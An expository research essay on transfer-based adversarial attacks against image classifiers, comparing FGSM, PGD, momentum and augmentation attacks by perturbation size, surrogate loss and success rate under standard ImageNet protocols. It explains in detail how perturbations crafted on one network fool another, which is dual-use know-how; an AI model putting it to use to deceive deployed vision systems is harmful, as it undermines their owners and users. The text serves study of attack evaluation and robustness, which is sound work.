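# Comparing Transferable Adversarial Attacks Fairly: Surrogate Loss, Perturbation Size and Attack Success Rate

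## Transfer attacks and the usual way of comparing them

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The difference between the changed input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. An attacker who has a full copy of the model can compute δ directly from it. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have that copy, so they compute δ on another model, the surrogate, and then try the adversarial example on the model they want to fool, the victim.

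Keeping a model private therefore does not protect it from transfer attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than one hundred of these attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Researchers rank the methods by attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies, and hold every method to the same limit on how much any single pixel value may change. Attacks within that limit can still differ a good deal in strength, so a high rank may reflect a better method or just a stronger setting. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what an attack computes.

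### What an attack maximises

A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the usual description: the network computes one raw score per class (the logits), the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability.

The loss measures how wrong a model's output is. Most papers on transfer use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it has no upper limit.

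The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss; an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_s(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

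In this formula, x is the original image, y is its correct label, f_s is the surrogate, and ε is the largest allowed change to any pixel value. The formula doesn't include the victim because the attacker has no access to its gradients. The attacker instead solves the problem on the surrogate and hopes that the solution also fools the victim. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the problem for a set of surrogates and averages the loss over them. A single surrogate is the simplest case.

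An attack of this kind is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, lowers the cross-entropy for that label instead of raising it for the correct one, and succeeds only if the victim returns the chosen label. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

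The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for a norm, a single number for the size of the whole perturbation. The general formula, with one term for each pixel value, is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and p = 2 gives the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and in the limit the norm equals the largest absolute change, which is the L∞ norm. The L0 norm doesn't come from this formula and is the number of entries that changed. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once. For example, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L1 norm of 7, an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4.

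The L2 norm grows with the number of pixels, which makes it awkward to compare across image sizes. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, therefore report the root mean square error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad N = \text{height} \times \text{width} \times \text{colour channels}$$

For the four values above, RMSE is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. RMSE never exceeds the L∞ norm, and the two are equal only when every pixel value changes by the same amount.

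Papers give pixel values on two scales, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first to the second, so a bound of 16 becomes about 0.063. Multiplying an RMSE by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the L2 norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388, so an RMSE of 7.3 on the 0 to 255 scale is an L2 norm of about 2,830, or 11.1 on the 0 to 1 scale.

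Carlini and Wagner built attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms but declined to call any norm the best, since none matches human perception perfectly.

### The standard attacks

Most of the attacks in these comparisons repeat one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(d_t)\big)$$

The step size is α, and d_t is a direction the attacker computes from the surrogate's gradient. The projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The update uses only the sign of each entry of d_t, so every pixel value with a nonzero entry moves by α.

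The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this step once, with α = ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* from a linear approximation of the loss. If g is the gradient at the original image, a small δ raises the loss by roughly the sum of each pixel value's change times its gradient entry. With every change limited to ε, that sum is largest when each pixel value moves the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, so δ = ε·sign(g).

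A straight-line approximation is poor over such a long step, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from a random point inside the bound. In their experiments on small images, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. Without the random start, the procedure is usually called I-FGSM (iterative FGSM).

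Iterating an attack raises its success rate on the surrogate but can lower it on the victim. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed adversarial examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%, while ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but the victim on only 22.8%. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits peculiarities of one network much as a badly trained model memorises its training data. The remedies are also adapted from methods used in training.

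Momentum is one of them. MI-FGSM (MI) keeps a running sum of past gradients, each divided by its own L1 norm, and follows the sign of the sum. In the same experiment, MI fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8% of images and still fooled the surrogate every time. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) modified MI into NI, which uses Nesterov momentum. In NI, the attacker first moves ahead along the accumulated direction and computes the new gradient there.

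Other attacks adapt data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its images. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DI (diverse inputs). Before computing the gradient at each step, DI resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros, with probability 0.5. Each step uses a single random draw, so any averaging happens across steps.

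TI (translation invariance) averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, 2019) allow shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, which would require 441 gradients per step. To avoid computing them all, they assume that small shifts hardly change the gradient, and blur a single gradient with a fixed kernel. SI (scale invariance), also from Lin and colleagues, averages the gradient over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

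| Attack | Direction d_t whose sign the step follows |
|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient at the original image; one step with α = ε |
| I-FGSM, PGD | gradient at the current image x_t |
| MI | μ·d_{t−1} plus the normalised gradient at x_t (usually μ = 1) |
| NI | as MI, with the gradient at x_t + α·μ·d_{t−1} |
| DI | gradient through a randomly resized and padded copy of x_t |
| TI | gradient at x_t, blurred with a kernel |
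| SI | mean gradient over copies of x_t at several brightness scales |

These modifications change different parts of the step, so researchers can combine them freely, and the same name can refer to several attacks. Adversarial examples that Xie and colleagues made with DI on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 35.5% of the time without momentum and 63.9% of the time with it. Wang and colleagues run DI, TI and SI on top of MI by default.

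### The common protocol

The success rate on the victim rises with ε. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues found that it grew roughly linearly for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI as they raised ε from 1 to 40. Any comparison therefore needs a common bound. Their settings became the usual ones: 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with ε = 16 out of 255 and 10 steps. The step size is ε divided by the number of steps, or 1.6, so a pixel value reaches the bound only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. Many later papers took their 1,000 images from a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

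Researchers now run targeted attacks for 300 steps. Earlier work stopped after a few, which made targeted transfer look harder than it is, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023). For one pair of surrogate and victim in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), an attack that directly raises the target label's logit succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300.

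The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still uses all of these settings: the 1,000 competition images, resized to 224 by 224, ε = 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255, and 10 or 300 steps. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The victims are seven other ordinary networks, four of them vision transformers, and five defended systems. New attack papers use similar settings. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses the same images, bound and number of steps, and *Season* (2026) differs mainly in using 5,000 images. Both set the step size to 2/255.

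The protocol has varied between papers. Xie and colleagues used 5,000 images and ε = 15. Lin and colleagues report 16 steps with a step size of 1.6, but their own rule for the step size, ε divided by the number of steps, implies 10 steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) departs from the protocol more deliberately, lowering ε to 4/255 for its main untargeted test on the grounds that success at larger bounds may come mostly from visible distortion.

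Papers also need to state the denominator of a success rate, because they choose it differently. Xie and colleagues kept only images that every network in the test classified correctly, whereas *Season* only requires the surrogate to classify them correctly. The formula in Wang and colleagues' benchmark divides by all adversarial examples, so an image that the victim gets wrong even without an attack counts as a success. This probably affects the results for their adversarially trained victim (a network whose training included adversarial examples). Every gradient-based untargeted attack scores between 39.7% and 49.7% on it, while most targeted attacks score almost nothing.

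Their "average" column includes the surrogate as well as the twelve victims. By that average, FGSM leads I-FGSM 30.3% to 27.7%. Over the victims alone, the figures are 28.7% and 21.7%, so FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

Careful reporting can fix the denominator and the average, but it leaves two other quantities uncontrolled because the protocol sets only the perturbation bound and the number of steps.

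One is the surrogate loss at which an attack stops. A success rate near 100% on the surrogate doesn't show this loss, because an image counts as misclassified as soon as any wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one. Two attacks can both fool the surrogate on every image while one leaves the correct label a probability of 1 in 100 (a loss of 4.6) and the other leaves it 1 in 1,000,000 (a loss of 13.8).

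The protocol also doesn't account for the total size of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of one attacker who changes a single pixel and another who changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. On a 224 by 224 colour image with ε = 16, changing one pixel value by the full amount gives an L2 norm of 16, and changing all of them gives about 6,208. The protocol records both as attacks at ε = 16.

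## Why attacks under the same bound differ in size and in surrogate loss

The RMSE at those two extremes is 0.04 for one changed pixel value and 16 for all of them. Real attacks fall in between, and their size depends mainly on how they turn gradients into steps. That choice also affects how high the surrogate loss climbs, but a larger perturbation doesn't always produce a higher loss.

### From update rule to perturbation size

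FGSM is close to the upper extreme because its single step uses the whole L∞ budget, as *Adversarial flows* (2024) points out. Its RMSE is about 15.6, slightly below the maximum, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255 (a value of 250 can rise by only 5) and a few gradient entries may be zero. Leaving about 5% of the pixel values unchanged would produce the same shortfall.

I-FGSM takes the same kind of step ten times, usually with α = 1.6. *Looking From the Future* (2024) notes that a signed step has the same L2 length whatever the gradient is, so each step on its own has an RMSE of α. Steps with opposite signs cancel, so a pixel value that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 above its original value, and one that goes up five times and down five times ends where it started. If the signs were independent coin flips, the RMSE after T steps would be α√T, or about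 5.1 with these settings.

Chen and colleagues used ten steps of 2, which would give an RMSE of 6.3 if the sign of each step were random. They measured an RMSE between 6.17 and 6.40 for PGD on three surrogates, and 7.31 on a fourth. These values show that much of the movement cancels, because ten steps in a constant direction would have taken nearly every pixel value to the limit. They don't prove that the signs are random, since a mixture of steadily moving and alternating pixel values could give the same RMSE. The figures also imply that this "PGD" starts from the original image, as I-FGSM does, because a random starting point inside the bound has an RMSE of about 9.2 before the first gradient step.

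Momentum keeps steps from cancelling each other as much. Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value over five steps are 3, −1, 1, −2 and 1. I-FGSM follows their signs (up, down, up, down, up) and ends one step above the start. MI follows the sign of the running sum, which is 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, so the pixel value rises at all five steps. In a real attack, the two methods would soon reach different points and so compute different gradients. As the sum builds up, it takes a larger opposing gradient to reverse its sign. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations on Inception-v3 had a higher cosine similarity with MI than with I-FGSM.

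Momentum makes the perturbation much larger. Chen and colleagues report an RMSE of about 12 for PGD with either ordinary or Nesterov momentum. On ResNet50, they report an RMSE of 6.4 for plain PGD. Adding data augmentation (DI and TI) raised it to 7.8, and adding momentum as well raised it to 11.8.

*Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation* (2019) compares MI with I-FGSM under both L∞ and L2 limits. Under an L∞ limit of 10, the mean absolute pixel change was 32% larger for MI than for I-FGSM on Inception-v3, and 23% larger on ResNet-152. Under an L2 limit, it was equal for the two attacks on Inception-v3 and nearly equal on ResNet-152. The extra size therefore seems to come from how signed steps add up within an L∞ bound, not from momentum itself.

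An attacker can also leave out the sign and step along the gradient itself. Chen and colleagues describe attack gradients as extremely large at a few pixels and small at most of them, so an unsigned step leaves most of the image almost untouched. Take 100 pixel values, one with a gradient entry of 16 and 99 with an entry of 1. An unsigned step that moves the first value by 16 moves each of the others by only 1:

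| One step on 100 pixel values | L2 norm | RMSE | Rise in loss, by the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, largest change 16 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 355 |
| Signed, every change 16 | 160 | 16 | 1,840 |

The signed and unsigned steps reach the same bound. The signed step raises the loss about five times as much, but its L2 norm is more than eight times as large. The signed step is therefore better if only the largest change is limited, but the unsigned step raises the loss more per unit of L2 norm.

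Some optimisers, such as Adam, fall between signed steps and plain gradient descent. Adam, a standard method for training networks, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Chen and colleagues ran it without the usual correction for the first few steps. In that version, the first step has the same length at every pixel value with a nonzero gradient, as with a signed step. Pixels with small gradients still move a good deal, whereas plain gradient descent hardly moves them. The step size for plain gradient descent is also hard to choose, because gradients vary so much between images that Chen and colleagues had to set it separately for each one.

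The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) collects criticism of the sign function, chiefly that it discards the gradient's magnitudes, and cites work in which scaled gradients transferred better than signed ones. Those comparisons also need a measurement of perturbation size, because if an attacker scales a gradient up and then clips it, more pixel values end at the limit and the result starts to resemble a signed step.

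### Step size, number of steps and the surrogate loss

A large perturbation can leave the surrogate loss low because FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss, and real losses are not linear. When Dong and colleagues raised ε towards 40, FGSM's success rate on the surrogate itself fell at the larger values, so on some images a larger step in the same direction restored the correct label.

Small steps can follow the curve, but signed steps of constant size can overshoot a peak or stop short of it. If the loss peaks when one pixel value is 2 above its original value, an attack with α = 1.6 moves that pixel to 1.6 above the original, then 3.2, then back to 1.6, and never gets closer than 0.4 to the peak. With a step size of 0.1, the attack would reach the peak in 20 steps, but ten steps would cover only half the distance. Step size and number of steps together determine how far an attack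 can travel and how precisely it can stop, so both affect the loss it reaches.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, describe the same problem algebraically. The sign of a gradient entry g is g divided by its absolute value, so a signed step of size α is an ordinary gradient step with step size α/|g|. Near a maximum, g approaches zero, so α/|g| grows, but the classical convergence conditions require the step size to shrink. They also cite a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that signed gradient methods can fail to reach the optimum even on simple convex problems.

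In Tao and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% at two steps and dropped to 15.5% at twenty. They attribute the drop to overshooting and oscillation, but shrinking perturbations are another possible cause. They define I-FGSM with α = ε/T, and if they applied that rule at each number of steps, independent random signs at each step would give an RMSE of about 11.3 for two steps and 3.6 for twenty. Dong and colleagues saw a similar decline as they increased the number of steps from one (equivalent to FGSM) to ten. The success rate of MI, whose steps cancel each other less, stayed high.

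With a fixed α the relation reverses, and more steps generally make the perturbation larger until clipping stops its growth. Chen and colleagues' LARA attack uses this by taking steps until the RMSE starts to fall. Applied to the combination of DI, TI and MI on VGG16, LARA raised the RMSE from 12.1 to 14.6 and the average success rate over nine victims from 51.0% to 57.6%. The extra steps probably raised the surrogate loss as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to perturbation size alone.

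### The weaker attack that transfers better

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM on the victim holds across many pairs of networks. In Dong and colleagues' single-surrogate experiments, FGSM beat I-FGSM in 22 of 24 such comparisons. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still treats a trade-off between strength on the surrogate and transfer as established.

Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than overfitting: FGSM makes much larger perturbations. An early 2021 version of their paper gives both quantities at ε = 16. The success rate here is the average error rate of nine victim models, three of them adversarially trained, on images that the surrogate classifies correctly.

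| Surrogate | FGSM success (%) | FGSM RMSE | PGD success (%) | PGD RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 58.11 | 15.57 | 60.34 | 7.31 |
| ResNet50 | 43.31 | 15.56 | 34.60 | 6.39 |
| InceptionV3 | 32.02 | 15.58 | 24.32 | 6.17 |
| DenseNet121 | 42.02 | 15.59 | 36.19 | 6.40 |

FGSM's perturbations are between 2.1 and 2.5 times as large as PGD's. FGSM also transfers better on three surrogates, by 6 to 9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large RMSE matters more for transfer than a precise direction. The surrogates and the undefended victims are all convolutional networks dating from 2014 to 2017.

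I think the table supports the weaker conclusion that a larger perturbation can make up for a poor direction. On VGG16, PGD beats FGSM with less than half the RMSE. PGD's perturbation is largest there, so its size disadvantage is smallest, which partly fits the size explanation. But FGSM's perturbation is still more than twice as large, so something else must outweigh that difference. Gradients computed on VGG16 may transfer to other networks unusually well. I can't test this from the table, because FGSM and PGD differ in direction and surrogate loss as well as in size.

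Momentum provides a better test of whether size explains transfer. FGSM already moves almost every pixel value to the limit, so no attack under the same bound can produce a much larger perturbation. Any attack that transfers better than FGSM must therefore do so for some reason other than size. MI transfers better than FGSM on every victim in Dong and colleagues' single-surrogate experiments, even though momentum attacks have an RMSE of about 12. Size may still explain part of MI's lead over I-FGSM. In 2017, Dong and colleagues suggested, as an alternative interpretation of their results, that steadier update directions produce a larger L2 norm, which may help transfer.

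FGSM's advantage also disappears when the attacker uses several surrogates. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on three networks together and tested them on a fourth. I-FGSM beat FGSM whichever of the four networks was held out, by 72.1% to 45.7% on Inception-v3 and by 43.5% to 35.9% on ResNet-152, where the gap was smallest. FGSM's perturbations were still as large as the bound allows. A direction that works on three networks presumably depends less on the peculiarities of any one, as the overfitting account would predict.

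Chen and colleagues also enlarged finished perturbations without further optimisation. Multiplying each perturbation by 1.2 and clipping it to the bound raised the RMSE by about 20% but hardly changed transfer. Success fell from 55.1% to 52.4% with VGG16 as the surrogate, rose from 23.5% to 25.9% with InceptionV3, and moved by less than half a percentage point with the other two surrogates. In a second test, they took perturbations from the combined DI, TI and MI attack and replaced every change smaller than 15 with random stripes of size 16. With VGG16, the RMSE rose from 12.1 to 15.7 and success fell from 51.0% to 43.6%. Success fell less with the other surrogates.

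The stripes overwrite changes that the attack had computed from gradients, which makes the stripe test harsher than it looks. Still, LARA started from the same attack, reached an RMSE of 14.6 by taking more gradient steps, and gained 6.6 points. Added size seems to help little or not at all unless it comes from further optimisation. Chen and colleagues' experiments at a fixed surrogate loss and at a fixed RMSE are more direct evidence on this than the FGSM and PGD table.

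*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) settles little because it tested attacks on medical images using networks trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on those images. FGSM was weaker on the surrogate (91.5% success, against at least 97.7% for the iterative attacks), while all six single-surrogate attacks succeeded on 80.5% to 81.4% of images on the victims. Many of these "successes" may be errors that the networks would make anyway. That would also explain why raising ε from 2/255 to 32/255 moved success on convolutional victims only between 75.5% and 79.0%.

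### Sizes of newer attacks

Recent papers often report size as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a measure of image quality in decibels. It converts directly to RMSE:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation, and each increase of 6 decibels halves the RMSE. When a paper averages PSNR over many images, the RMSE calculated from that average is only approximate.

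*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures seven attacks at ε = 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The seven victim models include vision transformers, and the average success rate covers these seven plus the surrogate. The last column below is converted from the paper's PSNR figures.

| Attack | Average success (%) | PSNR | Approximate RMSE |
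|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98 | 28.61 | 9.5 |
| MI | 42.86 | 26.92 | 11.5 |
| MDCSMI (MI with decaying steps) | 46.66 | 25.57 | 13.4 |
| DI | 57.05 | 26.89 | 11.5 |
| GRA | 74.69 | 26.62 | 11.9 |
| MDCSMEF (MEF with decaying steps) | 81.16 | 28.10 | 10.0 |
| OPS | 96.10 | 26.18 | 12.5 |

GRA adjusts the gradient using samples from around the current image and shortens the step where signs fluctuate. MEF searches for regions where the loss is high and flat. OPS randomly picks image transformations at each step.

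The RMSE for MI is close to the 2021 figure of about 12, but PGD's is much higher than the earlier 6.2 to 7.3. A random start would explain much of the difference, and Tao and colleagues, whose group also produced the newer paper, include one in their definition of PGD. So two papers can report results for "PGD" at the same bound but use perturbations of quite different sizes.

Perturbation size still confounds some of these comparisons. The decaying steps that Tao and colleagues proposed to remedy overshooting raise MI's success rate by 3.8 points, but they also make its perturbations about 17% larger, so part of the improvement may come from the additional size.

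Other gaps in the table are far too wide for a difference in size to explain. MI, DI and GRA have nearly the same RMSE, but their success rates are 43%, 57% and 75%. MDCSMEF has a lower RMSE than all three and succeeds more often. The PSNR figures in *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) are similarly clustered. Converted to RMSE, the figures for MI, NI, DI, SI and five later attacks all fall between 11.3 and 12.0. Unequal size therefore matters most when a paper compares an attack that uses momentum with one that does not, and less when both use it.

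Dai and colleagues also show that an attack's perturbation can be made smaller without transferring less well. They add a penalty on the largest pixel change to the attack's objective and tune the penalty's strength for each attack. With the penalty, MI's RMSE drops from about 11.5 to 8.6, while its success rate rises slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest change usually equals ε with or without the penalty, so the bound does not distinguish the two versions. Dai and colleagues think the penalty works by leaving fewer pixel values at the limit.

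## Deciding what to hold equal

Dai and colleagues' penalty gives almost no benefit to an attacker whose only limit is ε, but it considerably helps one who wants the most damage from a given amount of change. What to hold equal therefore depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

### A first-order formula

Let g_v be the gradient of the victim's loss at the original image. The linear approximation behind FGSM predicts that a perturbation raises this loss by the sum of each pixel change times its gradient entry. That sum is also a product of three numbers:

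$$\Delta L_v \;\approx\; \sum_i \delta_i\, g_{v,i} \;=\; \|g_v\|_2 \,\|\delta\|_2 \; a_v$$

The last factor, a_v, is the perturbation's alignment with the victim, which is the cosine of the angle between δ and g_v. Alignment is 1 when δ points along the gradient, 0 when it is at right angles to it, and negative when δ lowers the loss. Replacing g_v and a_v with g_s and a_s gives the rise in the surrogate's loss. The formula uses the L2 norm even for attacks under an L∞ bound, because the cosine is defined using L2 norms.

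For a given image, surrogate and victim, the two gradient norms are the same for every attack. If all perturbations also have the same size, only a_v can vary, so a fixed-size comparison ranks attacks by their alignment with the victim.

In a fixed-loss comparison, every attack raises the surrogate loss by the same amount c. To do that, an attack needs a perturbation of size c/(‖g_s‖₂ a_s). Putting this size into the formula gives

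$$\Delta L_v \;\approx\; c\;\frac{\|g_v\|_2}{\|g_s\|_2}\cdot\frac{a_v}{a_s}$$

The ranking now depends on victim alignment divided by surrogate alignment, a_s. A low a_s raises an attack's rank because an attack that increases the surrogate loss inefficiently needs a larger perturbation to reach c, and the extra size also affects the victim.

In an example with two attacks, all gradient norms are 1. Attack A has an alignment of 0.50 with the surrogate and 0.10 with the victim, and attack B has alignments of 0.25 and 0.08.

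| Attack and size | Rise in surrogate loss | Rise in victim loss |
|---|---|---|
| A at size 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| B at size 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| B at size 20 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

At perturbation size 10, A raises the victim's loss by 1.0 and B raises it by 0.8. To raise the surrogate's loss by 5, A still needs size 10 but B needs size 20, and at those sizes B raises the victim's loss by 1.6 and A by 1.0. The order reverses because A's alignment is twice B's on the surrogate but only 1.25 times B's on the victim. The two comparisons disagree whenever the attack with the better victim alignment leads by an even larger ratio on the surrogate.

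The ratio also measures overfitting to the surrogate. For each unit of surrogate loss gained, the victim's loss rises by 0.20 under A and 0.32 under B. B overfits less by this measure, although its direction is less effective against the victim.

A fixed-loss comparison does not penalise perturbation that affects neither model's loss. Suppose someone adds noise of size 10 to A's perturbation, at right angles to both gradients and to the perturbation itself. The size grows to 14.1 and both alignments fall by the same factor, so neither loss changes. At a fixed surrogate loss, the noisy attack therefore scores the same as the clean one. Scaled back to size 10, it raises the victim's loss by only 0.71, compared with 1.0 for the clean attack.

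The surrogate's gradient norm affects the ranking unless all attacks use the same surrogate. If one surrogate's gradient is twice as long as another's, an attack on it reaches c with half the perturbation size, and so affects the victim less at the same alignments. Surrogate choice also matters a great deal under the usual protocol. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this choice alone can produce high success rates.

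### Alignments in practice

To first order, the alignment of a signed step with the surrogate depends only on how unequal the gradient entries are. It equals the gradient's L1 norm divided by the product of √N and its L2 norm. It is 0.61 in the earlier example of 100 pixel values with one large gradient entry. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a measured average of 0.64 on 1,000 images, using the combined gradient of three networks.

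The method keeps the signs but weights each pixel value between almost 0 and almost 2, according to the rank of its gradient magnitude. This raised surrogate alignment by 31%, to 0.84. In a separate measurement on victims outside the surrogate set, alignment rose by 37.8% on average. If the two figures are comparable, the linear formula predicts about 38% more victim loss at equal perturbation size but only about 5% more at equal surrogate loss.

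The published test used neither control. It held ε and the number of steps equal, and targeted success on normally trained victims rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The weights average 1, but their root mean square is about 1.15, so each staircase step has an L2 norm about 15% larger than that of a signed step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger steps. The method also deliberately stops short of perfect alignment with the surrogate, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues expect an exact match to overfit.

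Victim alignments are much lower. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles to each other. Low alignment can still matter because images have so many dimensions. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with any given gradient, so an alignment of 0.03 is ten times what chance would give.

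### The bound of Demontis and colleagues

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used the same linear approximation to find a ceiling on what a transfer attack can achieve. They define transferability as the victim's loss on the adversarial example, not as a success rate. If the L2 norm of δ may be at most ε, the surrogate's loss rises most when δ follows the surrogate's gradient at full length. The victim's loss then rises by

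$$\Delta\ell \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\,\top}}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2}\,\nabla_x\ell \;\;\le\;\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$$

Here ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss, ℓ is the victim's, and ε limits the perturbation's L2 norm instead of the largest pixel change. The right-hand side is the rise in the victim's loss that an attacker with full access to the victim would get. The ratio of the left-hand side to the right is the cosine between the two models' gradients. Under an L∞ limit, the best perturbation for the surrogate is the FGSM step, and the right-hand side becomes ε times the L1 norm of the victim's gradient.

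The ceiling also depends on the victim. Strongly regularised models, whose training penalised complexity, tend to have smaller gradients, so the same perturbation raises their loss less, whichever surrogate was used to create it. An attack tested on these victims will look weaker than one tested on others, so a fair comparison should test every attack on the same victims.

In the L2 case, this bound is useful for comparing surrogates. The perturbation follows the surrogate's gradient exactly, so a_s is always 1, and fixed-size and fixed-loss comparisons on a given surrogate must give the same result. The two comparisons give different results for real attacks because those attacks depart from the gradient at the original image by taking signs, accumulating momentum or transforming the image. Each departure lowers surrogate alignment as measured at that image, and at equal perturbation size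 it helps only if victim alignment rises.

### Where the linear picture fails

The most serious omission is curvature. The next term in the approximation is half the curvature along the perturbation times the size squared, so doubling the size doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term. Suppose the victim's loss bends downwards with a curvature of 0.005 along both perturbations in the example, while the surrogate's loss stays linear. At a surrogate rise of 5, A's gain falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and B's from 1.6 to 0.6, so A again has the larger gain. Fixed-loss comparisons often compare a small perturbation with a large one, for which the formula is less reliable.

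Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, bound the error. For any perturbation within the L∞ limit,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

where γ is the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation anywhere within the limit. They measured γ on small images at ε = 8/255 for adversarially trained networks. It was around 10 when training had used attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 when training had used four steps or more. An error of 0.1 would leave the example's ranking intact, but an error of 10 could produce any order. The usual bound for transfer attacks is twice as large, and most victims have had no adversarial training at all.

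Chen and colleagues' rescaling test shows the problem on ImageNet. The enlarged perturbations should have raised the victim's loss by 20% more, but transfer hardly changed. Curvature is the more likely cause, since clipping removed almost none of the added size and so can't explain the result.

Clipping matters more for attacks that have already pushed many pixel values to the limit. Scaling up such a perturbation enlarges only the remaining values, which changes its direction and therefore its alignment. The bound also caps the perturbation's total size at ε√N. If that cap were 16 in the example, B could raise the surrogate loss by only 4, short of the target of 5.

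Curvature also complicates the choice of surrogate. *TRS* (2021) proves bounds on transfer that depend on both gradient similarity and the smoothness of the loss. Nearly orthogonal gradients alone don't guarantee low transfer, since two models' decision boundaries can still run close together. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two factors to explain why mild adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate but strong adversarial training makes it worse. Stronger training smooths the loss, which helps transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the victims', which hurts transfer. Changing the surrogate therefore alters several terms of the formula at once.

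The softmax makes the cross-entropy loss saturate. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is minus (1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. As an untargeted attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.01, the slope's magnitude rises from 0.01 to 0.99, so the same small change in the logit affects the loss about a hundred times as much late in the attack as at the start. In a targeted attack, the loss flattens as the chosen label's probability approaches 1. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, avoid the softmax by measuring the change in the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one.

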